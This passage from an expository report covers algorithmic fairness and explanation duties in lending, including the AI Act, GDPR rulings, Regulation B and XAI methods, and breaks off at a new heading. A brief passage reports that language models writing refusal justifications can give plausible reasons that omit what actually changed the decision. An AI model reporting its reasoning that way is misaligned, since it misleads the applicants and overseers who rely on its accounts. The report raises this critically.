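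Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that good figures on existing data aren't enough to establish that an alternative model is less discriminatory. A plaintiff could propose a rule that approves everyone in the lender's old records who repaid, along with everyone who has applied since. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no disparity among the new applicants, but be useless for lending. Less absurd models can have the same fault to a lesser degree. Laufer and colleagues therefore ask whether one can reasonably expect the alternative to be at least as accurate and have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates among people it hasn't yet seen.

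Audits can also mislead in hindsight. Suppose a lender has two models that look equally good during development and picks one at random. A year later, the records of new applicants show that the other model would have had a smaller gap. That is a good reason to switch, but weak evidence that the lender did anything wrong. A plaintiff who can compare hundreds of models will find some that look better by luck.

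A firm might also object that equal selection rates are mathematically incompatible with accuracy when the groups repay at different rates. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is true. They measure a model's usefulness to the lender as

U = (share of good borrowers approved) − λ × (share of bad borrowers approved)

where λ says how much the lender minds approving bad borrowers. If group 1 has the higher repayment rate, some rule with equal selection rates is at least as useful as the lender's model whenever that model's U is no higher than

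U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (r₁ − r₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, r₁ and r₂ are their repayment rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of good and bad borrowers.

Take 500 applicants from each group, of whom 350 in group 1 and 250 in group 2 would repay, and let λ be 1. Then U* = 1 − (500/600) × 0.2, or about 0.83. A lender that could see the future would approve only the 600 good borrowers. To equalise approval rates with the smallest loss of U, it would refuse 100 of the good borrowers in group 1, leaving 500 of the 600, which is again about 0.83. A realistic model might approve 80% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones, for a U of 0.5. That is far below 0.83, so a gap in approval rates isn't mathematically necessary at this lender's U.

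But the rule in this calculation requires perfect foresight, and the lender would have to refuse 100 people because of their group. The result rules out one excuse but doesn't give the lender a usable model, and Laufer and colleagues say such models won't always be available.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves every case exactly. But a firm with full information about the population could efficiently get very close to the best answer. In practice, even a crude search can help. They retrained one type of model up to 100 times on random resamples of census data, chose the version with the smallest gap on a second set of records, and tested it on a third. On average, the gap shrank as they tried more versions, with no loss of usefulness.

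Real lenders have less data than the theory assumes, and they don't know whether the people they refused would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test, designed for those conditions, of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The alternative must be at least as accurate for each group, so a model that narrowed the gap by making more mistakes about men wouldn't count.

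All these methods take the outcome to be predicted as given, which would have been a serious limitation in the hospital case. The top 3% of patients ranked by Obermeyer and colleagues' illness model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the top 3% ranked by their cost model. An auditor looking for an equally accurate predictor of cost would have rejected the illness model. Yet its top patients had 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% for the cost model's. Whether the illness model was an acceptable alternative depended on what the hospital ought to have been predicting, which an auditor could not determine by comparing accuracy.

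## Can records of how a model was built justify its rules?

The hospital model went wrong before training, when its developer chose to predict cost. Someone could have read every line of the finished model without learning why the developer made that choice. Selbst and Barocas propose that when people can't tell by intuition whether a rule is sensible, they can ask why the developers built the model as they did and compare the answers with what law and policy require.

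### The choices behind a score

Selbst and Barocas think an evaluator needs to know what values and constraints shaped the project, how they affected the model, and how the organisation turns scores into decisions. For example, a lender that wants profit may train its model to predict expected profit per applicant instead of the chance of default. A lender that wants to reach overlooked borrowers may pay for unusual data about them, which traditional credit scorers tend not to do.

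The invented lender made at least six choices that someone could defend or attack.

| Choice | Defence | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target: full repayment on time | Late payments cost the lender money | A borrower who finishes a month late counts the same as one who never pays |
| Training data: the lender's own past loans | Those borrowers had the same terms | The data include nobody the lender refused |
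| Features: income and domestic credit history | Both plausibly bear on repayment | A history abroad may be just as relevant |
| Model class: a table of four scores | Anyone can read it | It can't distinguish between good and bad risks in the same row |
| Threshold: 0.6 | A default costs 1.5 times what a good loan earns | The sum leaves out the harm to people wrongly refused |
| Option rejected: using rent payments | Collecting them costs money | In the earlier example, they cut errors from 50 to 26 per 100 applicants |

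Some of these disputes can be settled with arithmetic. Suppose the lender's file lists the gain from a good loan as $2,000 and the loss from a default as $3,000. The break-even threshold is then 3,000/5,000, or 0.6. If the accounts show that debt collection reduces the average loss to $1,800, the threshold should be 1,800/3,800, or about 0.47, and the applicant who scored 0.5 should have got her loan. Without the file, she could object that 0.6 seemed high, but she couldn't show which figure was wrong.

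How to use the score is a further choice. A credit union might send everyone with a 40% to 60% chance of default to a loan officer, while another lender with the same model might refuse everyone above 50%. Selbst and Barocas note that COMPAS was originally meant to identify people who would need social services after prison, though courts now commonly use it to decide whom to detain before trial. A justification for the original use doesn't also justify using the score for detention.

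### Reasons that the model doesn't contain

Selbst and Barocas imagine a lawsuit over a credit model that uses social media data and disadvantages Black applicants. The lead engineer knows that the data predict default but can't explain why. If the court insisted on an intuitive link between the data and default, the lender would lose at that point. With project records, the engineer might show that the team had tested the model with and without the data, and that the racial gap was smaller when the data were included.

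The same defence could justify the rule about applying before noon. Suppose the lender tested two equally accurate models. The one that used credit history approved 60% of people born in the country and 40% of immigrants, while the one that used the time of application approved 54% and 51%. If the lender chose the second model to narrow the gap in approval rates, it had a respectable reason that nobody could have found by reading the rule.

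That reason may satisfy a regulator concerned with discrimination. The woman who applied in the afternoon can still object that a refusal should rest on relevant facts about her, and the lender's record doesn't resolve that objection.

Selbst and Barocas don't think such reasons automatically win the case, and they consider cost harder to assess than reducing a disparity. They also point out that the records would show which alternatives the developers considered. This would help a plaintiff who has to produce a less discriminatory model, but it also gives a cautious lender a reason to test few alternatives or write little down. A duty to keep records would therefore have to include a duty to look for alternatives.

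### The comparison with government regulations

American agencies already have to justify rules in roughly this way. *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) compares building a decision model to writing a regulation. An agency usually publishes a draft with its reasons and data, invites comments, answers the main criticisms, and explains why it rejected other options. Judges often lack the expertise to tell whether the rule is good, so they examine the record for signs that the agency reasoned badly, such as ignoring an important factor.

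Strandburg argues that the duty to explain rules improves them even before anyone reads the explanation, because people who have to write out their reasoning notice its gaps and inconsistencies. She calls this the "show your work" phenomenon. The law demands reasons from officials precisely because nobody can see into their heads, so the common reply that human minds are black boxes too does not undermine the duty.

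An agency can explain much of a model's design in ordinary prose. Under Strandburg's proposal, it would publish which parts of a decision it had automated, what outcome and features the model used, and how officials should combine the model's score with other evidence. It would include a summary of the training data and the test results in the supporting record. The agency couldn't withhold the public description on trade secrecy grounds, but it would normally keep the training data confidential to protect people's privacy.

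The calculation that turns features into a score remains unexplained, and Strandburg accepts that this is a real loss. People can read a written rule and imagine a case it would get wrong, but they can't do that with an inscrutable model. The pneumonia researchers, for example, noticed the problem with asthma only when they read a simpler model.

The loss also affects anyone who has to work with the score. A judge who may depart from a recommended sentence needs to know what the recommendation is based on, and a loan officer who may overrule a score of 0.5 needs to know what produced it. By contrast, a court can apply a blood alcohol limit without knowing why it was set at that level.

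The parallel is weaker for private lenders. They don't normally publish draft rules for comment, and Strandburg acknowledges that the democratic arguments for giving reasons have less force outside government. The benefit of explaining design choices also depends on expecting a critical reader, but public bodies often buy their models from vendors under confidentiality agreements, which can keep the reasoning from the public and even from the officials who use the models.

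### Datasheets, model cards and impact assessments

Computer scientists have devised standard forms for some of this information. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed datasheets, which record why and how a dataset was collected, whom it covers and which uses it doesn't suit. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed model cards, short documents that state a model's intended uses and report its performance separately for different groups. A lender's card might show that the model makes more mistakes about immigrants, but the lender needn't include its reasons for choosing that model over another.

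An impact assessment covers the whole project and comes before the system goes into use. Selbst has proposed algorithmic impact assessments modelled on the environmental impact statements that American law has required since 1970. The developer would describe the options it considered, including doing nothing, predict the effects of each, and publish a draft for comment.

Since 2018, European data protection law has required firms to carry out a more private kind of assessment before they process personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) describes draft guidance from regulators that lists ten warning signs and calls for an assessment if two or more are present. The list includes scoring people and making automated decisions with significant effects, so an automated lender would normally need an assessment.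 A firm must consult the regulator if a high risk would remain, but it doesn't have to publish anything. An early draft of the law expressly named the risk of discrimination as a trigger. Legislators later moved that wording to the recitals, which help courts interpret a law but are usually not binding.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the AI Act, sets more detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Developers must manage each system's risks throughout its life (Article 9), write technical documentation before putting it on the market (Article 11), and build it to log events automatically (Article 12).

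Annex IV of the Act lists what the documentation must contain, and the list resembles what Selbst and Barocas asked for. It includes the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and where the training data came from. It doesn't call for a general account of the options the developer rejected. Regulators can demand the file, but the Act gives a refused applicant no right to read it. (She may have a separate right to an explanation of the decision.)

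Article 9 (European Union, 2024) requires developers to test a high-risk system against metrics and probability thresholds they defined beforehand, which would make the records harder to manipulate. If the file shows that the developer did so, an outsider can rule out that it afterwards picked whichever measure favoured its model.

None of these duties yet applies to a credit model. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and access to essential services. Under the Act's grace period, a system already in use by that date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.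 A lender that starts using its model by then could therefore avoid the duties for years.

The official reasons for the delay were that national authorities weren't ready and that technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, only in October 2026. Until the others appear, developers must decide for themselves how much documentation is enough. Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that they only provided more time.

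The 2026 law made one change that could improve the records. The Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission to organisations that use the systems, so a bank that bought its model could check for a disparity that the vendor never measured.

### How good the records are in practice

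Liang and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. An outsider would most need the limitations and evaluation sections to judge whether a use was justified. Most of these models have nothing to do with lending, and their developers wrote the cards voluntarily, so a legal duty might produce better ones.

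Requiring documentation might also produce forms that people complete without thinking. Heger and colleagues (2022) asked 14 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company to answer questions from a datasheet about their own data. The practitioners didn't connect the questions with the ethical concerns behind them, and they often had trouble supplying what an outsider would need to know. The study is small, but it suggests that writing things down isn't enough to make people reflect.

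Reading a datasheet seems to work better. Boyd (2021) gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with ethical problems deliberately built in and asked them to think aloud as they used it. The 11 who received a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The two studies suggest that records help most when they reach someone other than their author, which is a problem for assessments that stay in a company's files. Neither study tested whether records lead to fairer decisions.

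Outside certifiers could read these records critically, but Edwards and Veale describe a discouraging precedent. TrustE, a company that certified other firms' privacy practices, for years overlooked serious breaches by its members or punished them lightly. Like New York's hiring auditors, certifiers depend on fees from the firms they judge, so a strict one may lose customers.

A record can also be accurate when someone writes it but become misleading later. Selbst and Barocas describe a Chicago police list of the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime. The city sought funding for the project by saying it would offer those people more social services, but it ended up only putting them under surveillance. Anyone who had approved the list for its stated purpose would not have been approving the way the city used it.

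### Discovery and justification

Górski argues that even if the lender has kept excellent records, putting technical material in its letter to the refused applicant won't help her much. The argument uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but has to defend it with experiments. Górski thinks that a list of feature weights belongs to the context of discovery, like a record of a judge's brain activity.

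In Górski's view, a justification sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and argues from them to the decision. A bank therefore can't justify a decision by saying only that a credit agency gave the applicant a low score, just as a court can't justify a judgment by saying only that an expert witness decided the matter. Górski uses the term "regulatory fiction" for disclosures that formally comply with transparency rules but leave borrowers unable to act.

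In its letter, the invented lender could say that half of past borrowers with a stable income and a short credit history repaid, that it requires more than 60% because of what defaults cost, and that it doesn't count credit history from abroad because it can't verify it. The applicant could dispute each of these statements, but she could do little with a SHAP value of −0.175. The lender would find it much harder to write such a letter for the noon rule, since the EU directive Górski discusses requires lenders to assess consumers on relevant information about their income, expenses and other economic circumstances.

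The weakness of the argument is that reasons written after a decision may not have influenced it. A judge has to apply the law, and an appeal court can overturn a judgment if the stated reasons don't support it. A lender's letter usually gets no such review. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write these justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. That would be cheap, but the CV-screening experiments showed how easily such models produce sensible reasons that leave out what changed the decision.

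Development records could make a lender's refusal letters more trustworthy because the records date from before the refusal. If the lender tells an applicant that it can't verify foreign credit histories, the records should show that it looked into this when it chose the model's features. A reason that first appears in the letter deserves more suspicion.

### Aims that no record can justify

Careful work can still produce an unfair rule. The hospital model's developer could have truthfully documented complete cost data, accurate predictions and rough calibration by race, and a reviewer who checked only for careful work would have approved the model. But the same records would have shown that the model's target was cost, so anyone who saw the difference between cost and need could have objected years earlier.

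Sometimes people object to the project itself. Selbst and Barocas give the example of a predatory lender that uses an accurate default model to find people in underserved communities who will accept inflated interest rates. Even if the lender documented every step perfectly, people could still condemn the practice without looking at the model.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), including Barocas, extend this kind of criticism to a whole class of systems in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They mean systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision on the prediction. They examined eight, including COMPAS and a tool for scoring loan applicants, and found that the same seven objections applied to each:

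- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The outcome in the data often differs from what people care about.
- The people scored may differ from those in the training data.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
- The model may work worse for some groups, and this is hard to fix.
- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up the savings from automation.
- People change their behaviour once they know the rule.

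Wang and colleagues argue that redesigning the systems doesn't easily remove these faults, and that developers should have to show that using such a system isn't harmful.

The objection about good decisions applies to the refused applicant. She may have a 50% chance of repaying $10,000 over two years and a 70% chance of repaying $5,000 over three. If the lender has only made the larger loan, its data can't show that she is more likely to repay the smaller one. The lender could document this gap, but it would have to try offering smaller loans to close it.

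How far the criticism goes depends on the alternative to using a predictive model. A lender has to form some expectation about repayment, and a loan officer's guess has most of the same faults, so in lending the seven objections support restricting and checking prediction more than giving it up. They are stronger against jailing people because of a forecast. A defendant can accept that the developers of a risk score worked carefully and documented everything, and still deny that anyone should lose their liberty for what they are predicted to do.

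## What must a decision-maker explain under the law?

In the United States, a lender must give reasons to any borrower it refuses, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Under European data protection law, a person's right to an explanation depends on how much of the decision was automated, so much of the litigation has been about where the automated part ends. Two newer European laws require less automation before a right to an explanation applies, and one of them is specific to consumer credit.

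### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

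Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask a firm what it does with her data. If the firm makes decisions that Article 22 covers, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her the significance and expected consequences of the processing for her.

Lawyers began arguing over that phrase before the regulation took effect. Only recital 71, which isn't binding, explicitly mentions a right to an explanation of a decision. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the binding text therefore grants only a right to be informed, in general terms, of how a system works. Articles 13 and 14 support this reading, because they use the same wording for information a firm must provide around the time it collects the data, before it has made any decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if a person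 can use it, for example to contest a decision. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) still describes the right as implicit.

Górski cites an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court, which required firms to disclose only aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases. These weights can mislead an applicant. For the invented lender, the simple formula that best fits all four kinds of applicant gives income a weight of 0.4 and credit history a weight of 0.3. The refused applicant would learn that income matters most, even though her income is stable and the lender refused her because of her short credit history.

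### Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

The word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to let firms avoid the rule. If one company computed a score and another made the decision, neither would have made a decision solely by automated means.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this arrangement in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank an unfavourable score for a woman known in the case as OQ, and the bank refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score, it told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general. It withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The bank couldn't have explained the score either, because it had never seen the calculation.

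The court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the bank "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to sign a contract. The agency then needs one of the three exceptions and must answer requests for meaningful information about the logic behind the score.

The court didn't say how much a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A lender whose staff approve a third of the applicants with failing scores probably doesn't, and one whose staff overrule the score once in a thousand cases probably does, but it's unclear where the line falls between them. European data protection authorities had already advised in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, so having a reviewer sign off every score doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22.

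### The fine against Uber

Uber received the largest penalty under Article 22. In its statement *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French data protection authority, reports that its Dutch counterpart fined the company €824,990,000. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands.

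Uber temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud, and deactivated others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions. The decisions affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything through the platform.

Uber disputes this, saying that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that Uber has since appealed, and calculates that the fine equals about 72% of all GDPR fines issued in 2025. A fine this large gives firms a reason to put a person into the process. That might help drivers, but it might also take a firm outside Article 22 while changing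 few of its decisions.

### What counts as meaningful information

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what a firm has to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked for the logic behind the assessment. The data protection authority and then a court sided with her, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her little more information, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to enforce it. She sued again, and a Viennese court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

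The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach its result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

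That suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation. The invented lender could apparently satisfy it by telling the applicant that she would have scored 0.9 and got the loan if she had a long credit history. But the court also required an explanation of the principles "actually applied", which a counterfactual may not reveal. The second invented lender, which approves people without a stable income, could have told her much the same thing. A careful lender would therefore also list the data it used and describe how it used them.

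The ruling goes further than the Austrian and Dutch decisions on aggregate weights, because the firm must explain how it used this person's data. The explanation still concerns how the firm reached its result, and the court didn't require Dun & Bradstreet to show that its method was good.

Firms can no longer withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. A firm that makes the claim must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access where it would endanger a business secret, but the EU Court of Justice held that a member state may not settle the balance in advance. In May 2025, Rijo reports, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

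The procedure protects secrets better than full disclosure would, and it lets someone with legal authority check whether the claimed secrets are real. It is also slow. CK had to go through an authority and several courts over a €10 phone contract, and few people would do the same.

### Newer rights in credit and elsewhere

Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of a consumer's personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The argument over "solely" therefore doesn't arise. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision.

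Górski finds this trigger much clearer than the GDPR's but considers the content of the right nearly as vague. An account of the "logic" could be anything from a full set of equations to a remark that the lender used a model. Because the wording is so close to that of Article 15 of the GDPR, courts will probably look to the Dun & Bradstreet ruling for guidance.

Article 86 of the AI Act extends explanation rights to other fields, such as hiring and public benefits. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She then has the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, whether or not a human took part in making it. *The Right to an Explanation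 in Practice* argues that this right leaves many questions open and that existing GDPR cases can help answer them.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so Górski concludes that the directive applies instead in consumer credit.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since the original date in August 2026. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is postponed. An employer could argue that no hiring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, which would leave Article 86 with nothing to apply to. A rejected job applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before then.

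### American reasons for refusal

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must notify her, normally within 30 days of receiving her complete application. It must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't merely say that she didn't meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to be helpful.

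The commentary also describes acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose she gets 20 points for income and 15 for credit history. If people at or just above the pass mark average 40 and 30, her biggest shortfall is income, at 20 points. If all applicants average 30 and 35, her biggest shortfall is credit history, also at 20 points. A lender naming only one main reason could therefore truthfully name either. SHAP explanations also depend on the choice of comparison group, but American regulators faced this problem long before SHAP existed.

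The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. In the commentary's example, if a car's age was a real reason for refusing the loan, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to her creditworthiness. A lender that used the rule about applying before noon could comply by writing "time of application". Its letter would be accurate and specific, though a reader might well see that explanation as grounds for complaint.

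If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, issued two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to complicated models. In the first, from May 2022, the bureau stated that lenders may not use a model so opaque that they can't identify their specific reasons for refusing someone. It also warned that post hoc explanations may only approximate a model, so lenders would have to check their accuracy. In the second, from September 2023, it stated that lenders may not tick the nearest item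 on the bureau's sample list of common reasons if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of her shopping habits, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary remain in force, so a lender must still give specific and accurate reasons, and the statute makes no exception for complicated models. But the bureau no longer publicly commits to that reading, so a lender with an unreadable model has less reason to fear enforcement by the bureau.

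Colorado has passed a wider law, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 statute on high-risk AI systems that the state had postponed. The law covers important decisions in which automated technology plays a material part, in employment and housing as well as lending. It focuses on telling people about such decisions and giving them ways to correct wrong data and get human review. No one has yet tested how much it will add for a lender that already sends federal notices.

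The main rights differ most in what triggers them.

| Right | Trigger | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Automated processing of personal data in a credit assessment | An explanation of the assessment, and a review |
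| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system's output that the person considers harmful | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit or similar adverse action | Specific reasons |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | An adverse action based on a credit bureau's report | The bureau's name, a free report, and any credit score used with its key factors |

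### The same refusal in Vienna and Denver

Suppose the invented lender refuses the applicant in both cities in December 2026, and no employee looks at either application. As before, her ten years of credit history abroad are missing from the file.

In Denver, she gets a letter within 30 days that either gives the reason, that her credit history is too short, or tells her she can ask for it. The letter doesn't have to mention the score of 0.5, the threshold of 0.6 or what would have happened with a longer history. If the lender got her history from a credit bureau, the letter also names the bureau, and she can order her report and see that the foreign loans are missing. Under Regulation B, a lender that considers credit history must also, if she asks, consider information she presents to show that the history doesn't accurately reflect her creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to change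 its decision. No federal rule entitles her to have a person review the decision, and Colorado's new law can't help her yet.

In Vienna, the lender has to tell her that it has refused her, that it assessed her automatically, and how she can contest the result. She has to ask for the explanation itself. A good answer would tell her that the lender used two facts about her, that its model estimated a 50% chance of repayment, that it requires more than 60%, and that a long credit history would have raised her estimate to 90%. She could then send her foreign records to an employee and ask for a review. (A directive binds governments rather than lenders, so for the rights specific to credit she would rely on the Austrian legislation that implements it. Her GDPR rights apply directly.)

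| | Denver | Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| The main factor in the refusal | Required | Required |
| What change would have altered the result | Not required | May satisfy the duty to explain |
| Why the factor is relevant | Not required | Recommended by regulators |
| Review by a person | No federal right | On request |

The third row matters most for justification. The guidelines that European regulators have endorsed call for a firm to explain why it considers the categories of data pertinent and why the resulting profile is relevant to the decision. Górski cites this passage to argue that a proper explanation must include a justification. The guidelines aren't binding, and a lender might meet them by stating that credit history is a well-known predictor. A lender using the noon rule would have trouble giving even that brief a reason.

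Neither letter has to include a justification for the threshold. An applicant in Vienna might at least learn that the threshold is 0.6 and could then ask why, while an applicant in Denver may never find out that she missed it by a tenth.

### Whether explanation methods can meet these duties

A lender that uses a four-row table can write either letter by hand, but a lender that uses an unreadable model needs a program to supply the reasons. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that most research on such programs measures technical qualities rather than compliance with the law.

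Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, compared explanation methods with what several areas of European and German law require. A refused applicant needs an explanation of her own case, whereas product safety law concerns the whole model. They concluded that each area requires explanations with different properties and that current methods don't fully meet the requirements of any area. The main gaps are that the methods don't guarantee a correct account of the model or indicate how confident one can be in that account.

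The lender's own managers may need an explanation too. Under company law, directors remain responsible for decisions they base on a model's output, and may have to compensate the company if they breached their duty of care. Fresz and colleagues report that scholars disagree about whether directors may use opaque models. Some would allow it if the results are correct and the monitoring is well organised, while others think a decision that nobody can explain is unfounded. On the second view, a bank could have reason to avoid an opaque model even if no customer asked for an explanation.

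Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on several properties and worked out which properties each part of the AI Act requires. For Article 86, they decided an explanation should be faithful to the model, robust and short. A method's score is the average of its results for those three properties. The scores below, for four of the ten methods, are calculated from the published ratings.

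| Method | Faithful | Robust | Short | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactual explanations) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranked first of the ten methods, and changing the weight of each legal requirement by up to 0.2 didn't alter the rankings. But the ratings matter more than the weights, and they depend on judgment. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised all of them after reading the literature. If they had rated SHAP's faithfulness 3 instead of 5, its score would have fallen to 0.67, just below that of anchors. A lower rating would be defensible, because a 5 assumes that the program computes the values exactly, which is often impractical, and because Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models that SHAP made look harmless.

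The ranking also depends on how one reads the law. If courts interpret Article 86 in light of Dun & Bradstreet, a person may need to know what would have changed the result. Counterfactual explanations provide that information but SHAP doesn't, so the ranking could reverse. Sovrano and colleagues stress that a high score isn't proof of compliance and offer the scores as a guide to promising methods.

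American lenders must also give accurate reasons when they deny credit, but Regulation B contains no test for the accuracy of those reasons if nobody can read the model. If explanation methods give different reasons, the lender has to choose which ones to put in the denial letter, and the applicant won't know there was a choice.

### Whether the right is worth having

Some critics think that rights like these do harm by giving people a false sense of protection. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) calls them "reassuring but ultimately misleading". It argues that a legal explanation presupposes causes people can understand and reasons that justify the result, and that most machine learning systems offer neither. A counterfactual explanation describes a statistical pattern, so it can't make the decision legitimate, even if the Court of Justice was willing to accept that kind of information. The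 paper would keep explanations as an aid to auditing but not as the legal basis of accountability.

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, raises an objection similar to the peer-reviewed one but more practical. Douglas thinks the right is feasible only when people can read the model. Like Rudin, Douglas distrusts post hoc explanations, finding them a poor basis for overturning unfair decisions, and would restrict fully automated decisions to readable models. In lending, this might reduce accuracy only slightly. Douglas also makes a much more drastic proposal, which is not to automate any decision that depends on predicting what people will choose to do, such as whether they will default on a car loan. That would rule out the invented lender's four-row table as well as every neural network.

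Defenders of a right to explanation tend to value explanations for what people can do with them. *Enabling contestation*, a paper on AI in courts, argues that the right should be more than a procedural formality and should require systems that people can effectively challenge. *The Right to Explanation* presents the right as a way to make automated decisions more transparent and fair, but also identifies structural weaknesses in Article 86.

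The critics are right that an accurate letter can describe an indefensible rule, as one citing "time of application" would. But they underrate how useful a bare reason can be when the applicant's file is wrong. An applicant with ten years of loans who reads that her credit history is too short can tell, without knowing the model's logic, that something is missing from her file. In either city, she can then send the lender her records.

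## When do courts find an opaque decision unlawful?

An applicant whose file is accurate can still challenge the decision. She can argue that the rule behind it discriminates or, if a public body made the decision, that the procedure was unfair. Courts have heard both arguments in cases where nobody in the courtroom could describe how the system worked.

### Intent and effect

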